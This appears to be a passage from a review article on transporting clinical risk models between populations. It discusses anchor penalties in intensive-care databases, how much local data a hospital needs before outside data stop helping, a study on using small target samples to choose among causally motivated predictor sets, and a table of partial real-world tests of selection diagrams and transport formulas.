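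The method requires less causal knowledge than a selection diagram. The analyst only has to supply a variable that captures the differences between populations, in this case the name of the database. The penalty improved results even when the researchers used diagnosis codes as that variable, although the theory excludes them because doctors assign them at the end of a stay. This makes the method easier to use, but it also makes it harder to attribute the gains to the causal theory.

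Still, it is one of the few positive results in this setting. Londschien and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rockenschaub and colleagues in which many other methods for improving performance in new intensive-care units did little better than simple baselines. They also compare their results with those of Burger and colleagues (2025), who trained a large general-purpose model on intensive-care data and relied on scale instead of causal ideas. In a new hospital, that model performed about as well as one trained on several thousand local patients, which is similar to what the anchor models achieved.

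### When a few local outcomes are available

The intensive-care study also measured how much local outcome data a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. For five of the core databases, the outside data were as useful as data from about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they added nothing once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own. For predicting creatinine in the children's hospital, a model fitted to fewer than 100 local patients was as good as the outside model. With intermediate amounts of local data, the best approach was to refit the outside model to local data.

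*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines what causal knowledge can add at this intermediate stage. It gives two reasons why ordinary training often beats causal methods on realistic benchmarks. The source data are usually insufficient to identify which predictors are stable, and the stable ones may predict poorly in the particular target.

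They use an incomplete diagram to shortlist sets of predictors. In their example, a skin cancer model has two causes and two symptoms as possible predictors. One symptom depends on skin tone, which differs between the populations, and nobody knows whether the other symptom has changed. The model might therefore transport if it uses either the causes alone or the causes with the second symptom. The team fits a model for each set to the large source dataset, then uses a small number of outcomes from the target population to choose between them.

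The procedure first discards any candidate whose predictions are too far from those of a model fitted only to target data, which protects against using source data that make the predictions worse. It then combines the remaining candidates, drops those far from the combination, and repeats these two steps until no more are dropped.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove how many target patients this takes. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and is inversely proportional to the difference in target error between the best candidate and its rivals, so halving the difference doubles the number of patients needed. With fewer patients, no method can reliably benefit from the shortlist, even if it contains an excellent model and the source data are unlimited.

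The candidates tend to differ more in performance when the mechanisms change more, so causal knowledge should help most when the populations differ greatly. The creatinine results fit this prediction, since the penalty helped most in the databases least like the rest.

### Applications of diagrams and formulas

None of these studies tests the whole method, in which a team draws a selection diagram, derives a transport formula, predicts individual risks for a real clinic and compares them with the outcomes there. The experiments on the surgery estimator, for example, did not use patient data. Ploddi and colleagues write that methods of this kind are "rarely used in practice" and suggest that many researchers may not know of them.

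Ploddi and colleagues describe a clinical test of weighting in which Gao and colleagues fitted weighted models to predict sepsis in hospital. Weighting consistently improved the AUC, but it did not always improve the Brier score, especially for complex models. Gao and colleagues derived the weights from the data, without using a causal graph to identify which covariates the weights needed to include.

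Several applications to real populations come close to a full test, but each lacks at least one part of it.

| Study | What the researchers transported | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sepsis risk | A selection diagram |
| Londschien and colleagues | Risks and blood levels in intensive care | A selection diagram and a transport formula |
| Morrison and colleagues | The estimated accuracy of a lung cancer model | Lung cancer diagnoses in the target |
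| Bernasconi and colleagues | A causal model of heart disease after breast cancer | Heart disease outcomes in the second cohort |
| Cook and colleagues | The association of stimulant use with starting addiction treatment | Individual risk predictions |
| Cinelli and Pearl | Child survival with vitamin A | Individual risk predictions |

Cinelli and Pearl's calculation is the only one in the table that combines a selection diagram, a formula and a comparison with the target's outcomes. But it estimated the average result of a treatment and relied on outcomes from untreated children in the target.
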